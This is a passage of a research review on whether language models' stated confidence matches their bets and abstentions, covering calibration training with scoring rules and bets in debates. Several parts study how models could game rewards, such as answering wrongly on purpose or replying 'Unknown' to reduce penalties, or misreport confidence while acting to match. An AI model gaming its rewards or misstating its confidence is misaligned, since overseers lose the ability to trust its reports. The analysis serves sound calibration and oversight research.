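Wang and colleagues take the improvement in the last column as evidence that the models have useful confidence information but fail to use it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the improvement comes from answering less often. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero, which is at least as good as every figure in the table. GPT-5 nano improved the most because its average confidence was so far below the threshold that the program made it abstain almost every time.

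The share of decisions that fit a model's confidence is also hard to interpret. Qwen did best on this measure, despite having one of the worst point scores, because it was so overconfident that its stated probabilities often justified answering.

The prompt may have discouraged abstention. After explaining the scoring, it instructed the model to "provide your best answer in your own words" and state its confidence, which a model could reasonably interpret as a request to answer. In a second version, the researchers added an instruction to use its confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain when it wasn't confident enough, but this made almost no difference. The second version still requested the best answer, and both versions requested it before the confidence, so a model that didn't reason first would have decided whether to answer before it wrote down a probability.

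### Abstaining when confidence is low

Other prompts do get models to abstain, and confidence then helps to predict which questions a model leaves unanswered. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to answer every question. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which they rescaled using separate questions to improve calibration. The models then saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

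GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. A 0.1 increase in its earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any other predictor, such as how often GPT-4o got the question right over repeated attempts or how easily a search could find relevant information.

GPT-4o chose its abstentions poorly. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it still answered. On the separate calibration questions, its token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, abstaining on the least confident 57% would have raised accuracy to about 94%. Some of the shortfall arose because GPT-4o's preferred answer changed on 18% of questions once it could abstain. The prompt also falsely warned that some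 questions might have no correct option. A model could therefore abstain because a question seemed faulty, regardless of its confidence in the best of the four answers.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers averaged Gemma's internal activations on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones. They then added this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it from them, as the model processed new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when pushed most strongly towards high confidence.

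That effect is large, but how to interpret it depends on how the researchers chose the 50 questions. They ranked questions by the probability Gemma gave its best answer minus the probability it gave the abstention option. The direction built from these questions may therefore represent a tendency to choose "abstain" as well as confidence in the answer, and pushing along it would change abstention in either case. A direction built from questions with no abstention option would be a cleaner test of whether confidence affects abstention.

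In the last part of the study, the prompt stated a threshold, from 0% to 100%, and told the model to abstain if its confidence was lower. The model therefore didn't have to work out a threshold from a penalty, as it did in RiskEval. Models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and their earlier confidence still strongly predicted whether they would abstain. But they didn't apply the thresholds exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

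How often Gemma abstained depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases tested, it abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. So a model's failure to abstain under a single prompt, as in RiskEval, is weak evidence that it can't act on its confidence.

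Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was in its earlier answer. This stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did, but each measure improved predictions of when the model would abstain when added to the other. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so each seems to capture a different part of what guides the decision. An experimenter who compares a bet with just one of them can expect some disagreement.

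### Passing a question to a teammate

The Delegate Game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* measures a model's confidence only through its choices. The model receives a record of a teammate's performance on similar questions. For each new question, it either answers or lets the teammate answer, aiming to get the most correct answers for the team. Since the model never states its confidence, a tendency to report high confidence can't affect the result.

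The models ranged from Claude 3 Sonnet, released in February 2024, to Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in non-thinking mode, both from August 2025. The study measured the correlation between a model's choice to answer a question and whether it had got that question right in an earlier test, after removing what visible features such as topic and length could explain. The remaining correlation was positive for many models but never exceeded 0.3. A similar measure based on how widely the model's token probabilities were spread over the options reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

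These correlations are modest partly because other factors also affected the models' choices. OpenAI's models nearly always delegated too little, and some models often answered questions themselves even when the teammate had a perfect record. Models also misjudged signs of difficulty. Several delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. When models chose to answer, almost 30% of their answers differed from their earlier ones, so their confidence may have changed too.

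If a model can predict which questions it will get wrong, the team should do better than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, with gains of 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

### Accepting work that may fail

Barkan and colleagues offered models programming contracts that were closer to bets, since a model gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, with hidden reasoning switched off. They chose the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve.

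To see whether a model's choices fitted its stated chances of success, they looked for the threshold that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. They did this separately for each level of past profit, because the amount a model has already won or lost may affect how much risk it takes. At the threshold $p_T$, a model with profit $w$ should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

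$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

Here $u$ is the model's utility function, which the researchers could build up one dollar at a time. The thresholds predicted nearly all of the models' decisions, and every model appeared risk-averse.

This agreement between stated probabilities and decisions is less impressive than it sounds. The models gave both in the same short reply, with the probability first, so they could have made the decision match the number they had just written. If a model accepts every contract, a threshold will fit its decisions perfectly whatever probabilities it states, so the fit is uninformative. The apparent aversion to risk may only reflect the prompt, which told the models to decline any contract on which they weren't confident of success.

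Even perfect agreement between the models' bets and their stated confidence wouldn't have made their decisions good, because all the models overestimated their chances of success. They were also overconfident on single programming tasks, although the prompt warned that failure would be "a very costly mistake". On longer software tasks, where the researchers asked for a new estimate after every step, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident with each step. A model that bets according to an inflated probability bets too much, so an observer who saw only the bet would also overestimate the model's chances.

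### What decisions add to the stated probability

These comparisons all depend on knowing what a model is trying to achieve, because a model that declines a favourable bet may have a low credence or may care a lot about losses. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed two tests that avoid this problem.

The first test checks whether a model's decisions contain information about the truth that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 0.30 chance of having heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If the disease is more common in the first group, the model's decisions reflect information that the 0.30 leaves out. This holds whatever weight the model gives to missed diagnoses and false alarms. The second test checks whether the model shifts towards actions that suit a sick patient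 as its stated probability of illness rises. The researchers prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour could come from a roughly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities.

The experiments tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025. The models assessed patients for heart disease and diabetes, and children with fever or persistent crying. Each model gave the probability of the condition in one conversation and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision in another.

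Every model failed the first test on every task, but mostly by a small amount. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5% for GPT-5 at high effort and 15% for Llama. The models did better on the second test, where only Llama's choices on the fever task clearly moved in the wrong direction.

A model could fail the first test without hiding anything. If its stated probability is a slightly noisy reading of its credence, its decision provides a second reading, and the two together predict the truth better than the stated probability alone. Passing wouldn't prove honesty either, since a capable model could misreport its beliefs and choose its actions to match.

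Yamin and colleagues also tested whether describing a proper scoring rule changes the probabilities a model gives. They asked for the same probabilities again, but added that the answers would be evaluated by squared error, as in the Brier score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Only Llama's changed substantially more. Describing the rule in the prompt therefore seems to have had little effect on the stronger models' answers, though this doesn't show what the same rule would do as a reward in training.

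### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a model has credences in the working sense. The test covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, both from 2026. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

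Each model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Four of the decisions were bets that the model could accept or decline. If it accepted, it would lose 1 point if the event was false and gain 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if it was true, so the bets broke even at probabilities of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Eight other prompts presented the same choices without a bet. Four of them stated the threshold directly, as in "screen the patient if the probability is at least 20%", and the other four stated how bad one mistake was relative to the other, such as a missed case being four times as bad as an unnecessary test.

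The researchers assumed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For decision $j$, the model's chance of acting depends on $z$ through

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{1-\Pr(\text{act})}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\beta_j$ is positive, so a higher $z$ always makes the action more likely. The values of $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ give the point at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and this can be compared with the break-even probability. The researchers estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

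For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability provided more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. If that holds more widely, asking such a model to bet as well would add little information to its stated probability.

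Weaker models were less consistent, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action when the prompt gave a threshold or the costs of mistakes. Loss aversion would have this effect. If a bet offers 4 points for a win and takes 1 for a loss, a bettor who counts losses twice as much as gains should accept only when the probability of winning is above 33%, instead of 20%. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose decisions were also closest to the thresholds the prompts implied.

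The researchers then measured how much the credences of Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 vary between attempts. They had each model reason about a case several times and asked for the probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Decisions were also generally easier to predict from answers that followed the same reasoning than from those that followed different reasoning. A model's credence can therefore differ somewhat between two conversations, so we should expect some mismatch between a report in one and a bet in the other.

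These results are much more favourable than those of Pal and colleagues, but both the tasks and the models differ. Smolin and Wilder gave no market price and didn't ask the models how much to stake. Their questions were also all about the outside world. A model that bets sensibly on whether a patient is ill might still bet badly on whether its own answer is right, if training has made it overconfident in its own answers.

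### Five explanations for the same small bet

Claim C from the running example shows why a mismatch is hard to interpret. Suppose a model says that its probability is 0.65, and a prompt offers it a bet at even odds with 100 points and logarithmic utility. The Kelly stake is 30 points, but the model stakes 10, as if its credence were 0.55. There are at least five possible reasons:

1. It got the arithmetic wrong.
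2. It treated the price of 0.50 as evidence and averaged it with its own view.
3. Its credence is unstable and happened to be 0.55 when it bet.
4. Its credence was 0.55 all along, and the 0.65 was inflated.
5. It isn't trying to maximise the payoff in the prompt, and bets cautiously out of habit.

Two small changes to the experiment would distinguish between most of these. The first is to show the model the price and ask for its probability again. The second is to offer the same bet at a price of 0.60, which is between the credence the model stated and the one its stake implied.

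| Explanation | Probability stated after seeing the price of 0.50 | Side of the bet at a price of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 0.65 | For the claim |
| Deference to the price | 0.55 | For the claim |
| Unstable credence | Varies | Varies |
| Inflated report | 0.65 | Against the claim |
| Payoff not pursued | 0.65 | For the claim |

The second change works because a model that defers to the price moves its credence only part of the way towards it. At a price of 0.60, such a model would put the probability of claim C at about 0.62 and still make a small bet in its favour, whereas a model whose real credence is 0.55 would bet against the claim. Repeating both questions in new conversations would show whether the credence is unstable. If it is, the average stake over many attempts should be close to 30 points.

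Wrong arithmetic and an ignored payoff look the same in the table, so telling them apart takes a further test. The experimenter can replace the stake with a series of bets to accept or decline, as Smolin and Wilder did, which leaves almost nothing to calculate. If the model now chooses well, arithmetic was the problem. The experimenter can also change the payoff from logarithmic to linear. A model that responds to the payoff should then stake all 100 points, while one that ignores it will stay near 10.

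The evidence points to different explanations for different models. Gemma 2 9B couldn't bet sensibly even on a fair coin, so its bets on Metaculus questions are weak evidence of its credences. GPT-4o bet on the coin perfectly, so poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain its inconsistent bets on real questions. Some of those bets could be due to an inflated report or a lean towards "Yes". The RiskEval models look most like agents that ignore the payoff, though this is uncertain because they were asked for a best answer. Deference to the price is the least tested of the five explanations. None of these studies showed a model the price and then asked for its probability again without a bet.

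There also appear to be no published tests of this kind on the models released in the fall of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. Repeating the Metaculus experiment with newer models would require new questions, because the models' training data may include the outcomes of the old ones. The new experiment should also choose prices at random and tell the models that it does, so that they have no reason to defer to the market. It should include bets on the models' own answers, because the studies that found the closest agreement between bets and beliefs didn't test those.

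## Training models with scores and betting payoffs

The experiments with language models described so far left the models unchanged. Todasco prompted each forecaster to "hope to earn a lot of LLMCoin", but winning or losing coins did not change its parameters. In reinforcement learning, a payoff does change the model. The model writes several replies to a question, a program scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. This works whether or not the prompt mentions the score.

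The proofs about proper scores are therefore more relevant to training, but they only identify which behaviour earns the highest expected reward. Training can stop well short of that behaviour, and the algorithm may alter the reward before using it.

### A log score as a betting game

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, describe confidence as a bet that should be large when the model is sure of its answer. Training works as follows:

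1. The model answers a trivia question, and the answer is then fixed.
2. In a separate step, the model gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a probability $r$.
3. The program compares the answer with the answer key. The reward is $\ln r$ if the answer is right and $\ln(1-r)$ if it is wrong, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.
4. The training algorithm adjusts only how the model chooses the number.

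To avoid infinite penalties, the program treats a confidence of 0 or 10 as slightly less extreme.

This reward is equivalent to a bet because, before rescaling, it equals, up to a constant, the growth in the logarithm of a bankroll that the model splits between "right" and "wrong" at even odds. But the model in effect gets a new bankroll for each question instead of a shared budget, so confidence in one answer doesn't reduce what it can bet on the next.

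The main experiment trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the TriviaQA question set. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and accuracy stayed at 63%. A separate classifier that read the model's internal activations was about as well calibrated (ECE 0.019) but had a lower AUROC (0.82).

### Why rewarding only right answers encourages guessing

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0, so the model should always guess. It also has no incentive to report its confidence honestly, because the reward doesn't depend on the confidence it reports.

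Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$y-(r-y)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the reported confidence is $r$, the expected reward is $p^2-(r-p)^2$. The reward is highest when $r=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

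The bridge example shows why the reward needs both terms. Suppose the model thinks there is a 0.65 chance that the bridge opened in 1932 and a 0.10 chance that it opened in 1934. It is certain that the bridge did not open in 1832. The table gives the average reward for four replies:

| Reply | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932, 65% confident | 0.65 | −0.23 | 0.42 |
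| 1932, 100% confident | 0.65 | −0.35 | 0.30 |
| 1934, 10% confident | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1832, 0% confident | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only correctness is rewarded, 1932 earns the same reward at either confidence level. If only the Brier penalty is applied, the best reply is an answer the model knows is wrong, given with zero confidence, because that incurs no penalty. Only the combined reward favours the first reply.

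The combined reward still encourages guessing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, reported at 5% confidence, earns 0.0025 on average, slightly more than zero, so the model should guess and say that it is guessing. The reward also favors improvement on questions the model already usually gets right. Under correctness alone, raising the chance of a right answer by 0.05 always adds 0.05. Under the combined reward, going from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.0075, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.0925. In principle, this could slow progress on hard questions.

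Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Training with the combined reward gave an accuracy of 62.1% and an ECE of 0.03. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0%, an ECE of 0.37, and an AUROC of 0.50. That ECE equals the model's error rate, which, like the AUROC, is what one would expect if it claimed near-certainty about every answer.

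On mathematics problems, the combined reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. But a separate classifier trained to judge the answers had the same ECE and a better AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67. Training a model to report its own confidence takes less compute than running a second model, but it isn't always more informative.

The researchers also found that training with the combined reward lowered ECE far more than prompting did. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty before giving its confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 without that analysis.

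### When calibration costs accuracy

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition under which a model has no incentive to make deliberate mistakes. Let $f(r)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $r$, and $g(r)$ the reward for a wrong one. Suppose a model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting $r=p$. Its expected reward is then $p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p)$, which changes with $p$ at a rate of $f(p)-g(p)$. An answer that is more likely to be right therefore never has a lower expected reward, as long as $f(r)\ge g(r)$ at every confidence level. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, checking that $f(0)\ge g(0)$ is enough.

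If the Brier penalty has weight $k$, a right answer with zero confidence gets a reward of $1-k$ and a wrong one gets 0, so $k$ can be at most 1 or the wrong answer would get the higher reward. At $k=2$, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. On those questions it would do better to answer wrongly on purpose and report zero confidence. An unclipped log score has this problem at any weight, because a right answer with zero confidence gets a reward of minus infinity.

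Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
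| Brier or log score alone | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

As the theory predicts, the double-weight Brier penalty did the most damage, in relative terms, on hard questions. Some of the models learned to reply "Unknown" with zero confidence. Rewarding Doubt used only a log score but avoided this problem because it fixed the answers in place before training the confidence.

A bad incentive didn't always do much harm, however. The double-weight penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee good answers. It removes the incentive to answer wrongly, but the model can still learn badly for other reasons. With one reward that met the condition, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, accuracy on the easier problems of the second set was 33%, compared with 53% when the model was rewarded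 for correctness alone.

### Scoring every possible number at once

Reinforcement learning gives feedback only on the confidence that the model happened to state. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this by working directly with token probabilities. After the model answers, the program reads the probability $q_i$ that it would give each whole number $i$ from 0 to 100 as its confidence. The loss, which training reduces, is the average Brier score over all 101 numbers:

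$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a 0.65 chance of being right. The expected loss is lowest, at 0.2275, if the model always outputs 65. If it outputs 50 half the time and 80 the other half, its average is still 65 but its expected loss is 0.25. The model therefore minimizes its expected loss by putting all of its probability on a single number. This makes the $q_i$ unlike stakes spread over rival answers, even though they add up to 1.

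Because each answer gives feedback on every possible number, training needs little data. Training on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one answer each, took four minutes on four GPUs. The results varied greatly between models. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5-7B. Honesty provably minimises the loss for all three models, so Qwen's remaining error shows how far training can fall short of the ideal.

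### Abstaining as a bet at fixed odds

A simpler kind of reward uses the same points as RiskEval: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong one. Answering is then a bet at fixed odds, with a threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the formula for any three rewards:

$$\text{threshold}=\frac{R_{\text{abstain}}-R_{\text{wrong}}}{R_{\text{right}}-R_{\text{wrong}}}$$

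In the running example, a penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 0.75. An ideal model would assert claims A and B, with credences of 0.95 and 0.80, and abstain on C and D. An observer would learn that the model's credence in C is below 0.75, but not whether it is 0.65 or 0.05. A trained model's choices at one threshold are enough for a user who always faces that penalty, but not for one who needs to compare A with B or use a different threshold.

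Averaging over all thresholds recovers the full probability, just as a series of bets at different prices does. Suppose a stated confidence of $r$ commits the model to answering at every threshold $t$ below $r$, where it gains $1-t$ if it is right and loses $t$ if it is wrong, and to abstaining at every threshold above $r$. Its average payoff is then exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues used. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived the reward from such an average and used it to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, the model's AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.90, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5. However, GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, and the small model solved 40%. Many of the small model's failures may have been on problems that were obviously too hard for it, so the comparison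 doesn't show that it is better in general at judging its own answers.

Abstention rewards can also go wrong in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the abstention reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. But *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can lead a model to abstain on everything. Many training algorithms compare several replies to the same question. If all the replies to a hard question are wrong answers or abstentions, the abstentions always score higher, so training favors abstaining. Once the model always abstains, every reply earns the same reward, and comparing replies no longer provides a training signal.

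### A penalty that disappeared in training

A more flexible model would adjust to whatever threshold the user wanted. Wu and colleagues tried to train one by putting a random threshold $t$ in each prompt and penalizing each wrong answer by $t/(1-t)$. But the model abstained about equally often at every threshold, even though both the prompt and the reward formula included the correct penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to a standard step in the training algorithm. For each group of replies to one question, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four replies are wrong and four abstain. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. With a threshold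 of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. After the division, a wrong answer counts as −1 and an abstention as +1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no extra effect on the model.

The researchers removed the division. Very large penalties could then have dominated training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds, which doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. Averaged over eight sets of questions, their version of Qwen3-4B abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the threshold, but its accuracy was still below the 90% the user asked for.

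He and colleagues also used Damani and colleagues' reward to train a model to state its confidence, and had a program withhold any answer whose confidence was below the threshold. On a points score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, this approach scored higher than training on thresholds with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) but lower with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.236 against 0.261). The stated confidences were all multiples of 0.1, so the program withheld the same answers at thresholds of 0.81 and 0.89. The model trained on thresholds responded to much smaller changes in the threshold.

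### Transfer to new tasks

Calibration is more useful if it carries over to questions unlike those the model was trained on. The table compares results before and after training for one model from each of the three main designs. The new tasks vary by study and include medical, commonsense, science and mathematics questions.

| Study | ECE, training task | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, training task | AUROC, new tasks |
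|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.37 → 0.20 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 0.53 → 0.65 |
| Damani and colleagues | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Li and colleagues (Llama) | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |

All three improved on new tasks, but their calibration was much worse there than on the training task. Some failures are also not visible in the averages. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' study, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical questions but did not improve on commonsense ones. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. On unfamiliar data, the total often exceeded 1, but calibrated probabilities can't add up to more than 1 when only one answer can be right.

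These studies used small open models, most with two to nine billion parameters and the largest with 30 billion. Many of the models began with an AUROC barely above chance. The newer models that Meyer and colleagues tested already had AUROCs above 0.93 on easy trivia without special training, so training them with the same rewards might produce much smaller gains. It might still help them on hard questions, or make their answers shift less when the prompt's wording changes.

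### Whether trained reports govern behaviour

A model could learn to state accurate probabilities without using them to decide whether to answer, search or bet. The three main designs don't reward it for making such decisions. When better confidence estimates improved results, it was usually because a program acted on them. For example, Li and colleagues sent a model's least confident answers to the stronger GPT-4o for revision. With the same number of revisions, final accuracy was up to 9.3% higher when they chose the answers using the trained model's confidence instead of the untrained model's.

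Some evidence suggests that training changes more than the number. Li and colleagues trained Llama on percentages, then asked it to express uncertainty in its own words. GPT-4o converted phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" into percentages, which had an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the untrained model's phrases. However, the same method taught Llama to judge GPT-4o's answers slightly better than GPT-4o did. The trained number may therefore partly be a forecast of which answers tend to be right, which a model could make without using anything that guides its own choices.

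The threshold-trained models change their behaviour, but they don't state a probability to compare it with. Kumaran and colleagues' work on models without this training suggests that a model's stated confidence could fail to match its choices, because token probabilities helped to predict abstention even after controlling for stated confidence. This was still true when both measures were recalibrated. Training might therefore improve stated confidence without changing the other influence on abstention.

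None of these studies appears to have tested this directly. An experimenter could train a model only on its stated confidence, then let it choose whether to answer or abstain under different penalties in new conversations. If the model's stated confidence guides its behaviour, its choices should move closer to the right threshold for each penalty, even though training never rewarded those choices.

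### Training with a shared budget

No published study appears to have trained a language model to divide one limited stock of points among separate questions. Grady and colleagues' football environment comes close, with a single bankroll, three past seasons set aside for training, and a reward equal to the change in the logarithm of the bankroll after each matchday. But their experiments only tested existing models.

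Some training methods make the reward for one answer depend on other answers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a set of questions, finds the confidence threshold that would keep errors within a chosen limit, and uses that threshold to reward each confidence score. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining with a penalty that depends on the current batch. The model can't run out of points in either method, so high confidence in one answer doesn't force it to lower its confidence in another.

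A shared budget makes it hard to tell how much each stake contributed to the reward. Suppose a model bets similar amounts on ten unrelated claims and its reward is the total payoff. The standard deviation of the total is about 3.2 times that of the payoff from one claim, so detecting the effect of a change in one stake takes roughly ten times as many batches as it would using that claim's payoff alone.

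Rewarding each stake separately would reduce the noise, but the program would have to subtract a penalty for the points that each stake takes from the others. The right penalty per point is the expected payoff that one more point in the budget would add, which changes from batch to batch. The program can't calculate it without knowing the model's credences, which the stakes are supposed to reveal.

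A practical design would fix the answers first, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did, and then have the model divide its points among the same ten answers several times. The algorithm would compare the total payoffs of these divisions. Because the answers don't change, any stake that is the same in every division contributes equally to each total and doesn't affect the comparison.

Holding the answers fixed also matters if the model can bet against its own claims. With the quadratic fee, a model earns 0.045 on average by giving an honest answer with a credence of 0.65, but it is certain to earn 0.5 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and placing a full bet against it.

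## Bets placed by models in debates

Every reward in the training studies depended on an answer key. Many of the questions people most want to give an AI system have no key, and checking the answers from scratch is too slow or too hard. *Debate* is one proposed solution. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which one won.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that judging a narrow dispute would be much easier than answering the whole question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program while a second model looks for flaws. The second model objects to one function, the first defends it, and after a few exchanges they disagree only about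 which version of a software library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle far harder problems this way than it could alone, but they assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power.

Debaters could also bet on their own side, and a judge might learn something from how much each was willing to risk.

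### Two debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions over three rounds. After each speech, the debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on winning. The study had four set-ups, with 60 debates in each.

When different models debated each other, the average bet rose from 72.9 after the first speech to 83.3 after the last. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides' final bets were 75 or more. When a model debated a copy of itself, the average rose from 64.1 to 75.2. Telling the model that it had exactly a 50% chance of winning brought the first bet down to 50.0, but the average still rose to 57.1 by the end. In the fourth set-up, the two copies could see each other's bets, and the average again rose.

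This design can detect overconfidence without an answer key or a judge's verdict. Exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated debaters would on average give themselves a 50% chance of winning. If the bets are read as probabilities, then in debates between different models the first bets were on average 22.9 points too high and the last bets 33.3 points too high.

Two calibrated debaters can both expect to win if each knows something the other doesn't, but they can both be at 75% or more in at most a third of debates. Suppose this happens in a share $f$ of debates, each of which has one winner and one loser. The win rate for bets of 75 or more is highest if each remaining debate has exactly one side at 75% or more and that side always wins. The rate is then $1/(1+f)$, which is at least 0.75 only if $f$ is no more than one third. The 61.7% share is nearly twice that limit.

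The check measures calibration but not discrimination. All ten models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

### What the bets were worth

An appendix to the study says that each debater started with 100 tokens and that the winner took both bets. If the models had tried to maximise tokens under that rule, they would have bet nothing. A debater with a probability $p$ of winning, who bets $b$ against an opponent's $c$, expects to gain

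$$p\,c-(1-p)\,b$$

A larger bet increases what a debater loses if it is defeated but not what it wins, so the best bet is zero at any $p$ below 1. One model wrote in its private notes that it was betting the maximum for "the max dividend", which suggests that it assumed a different payoff. The published prompts don't include the one that asked debaters for their bets, so it is unclear what the models knew about the tokens. Prasad and Nguyen analyse the bets as probabilities of winning. Since the tokens also didn't limit bets across debates, the bets are best read as statements of confidence.

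The simplest fix is to match the stakes, so that the winner gains only as much as it risked. The result is an ordinary even-odds bet, where a debater should stake everything or nothing. A careful debater should also take into account why its opponent is betting.

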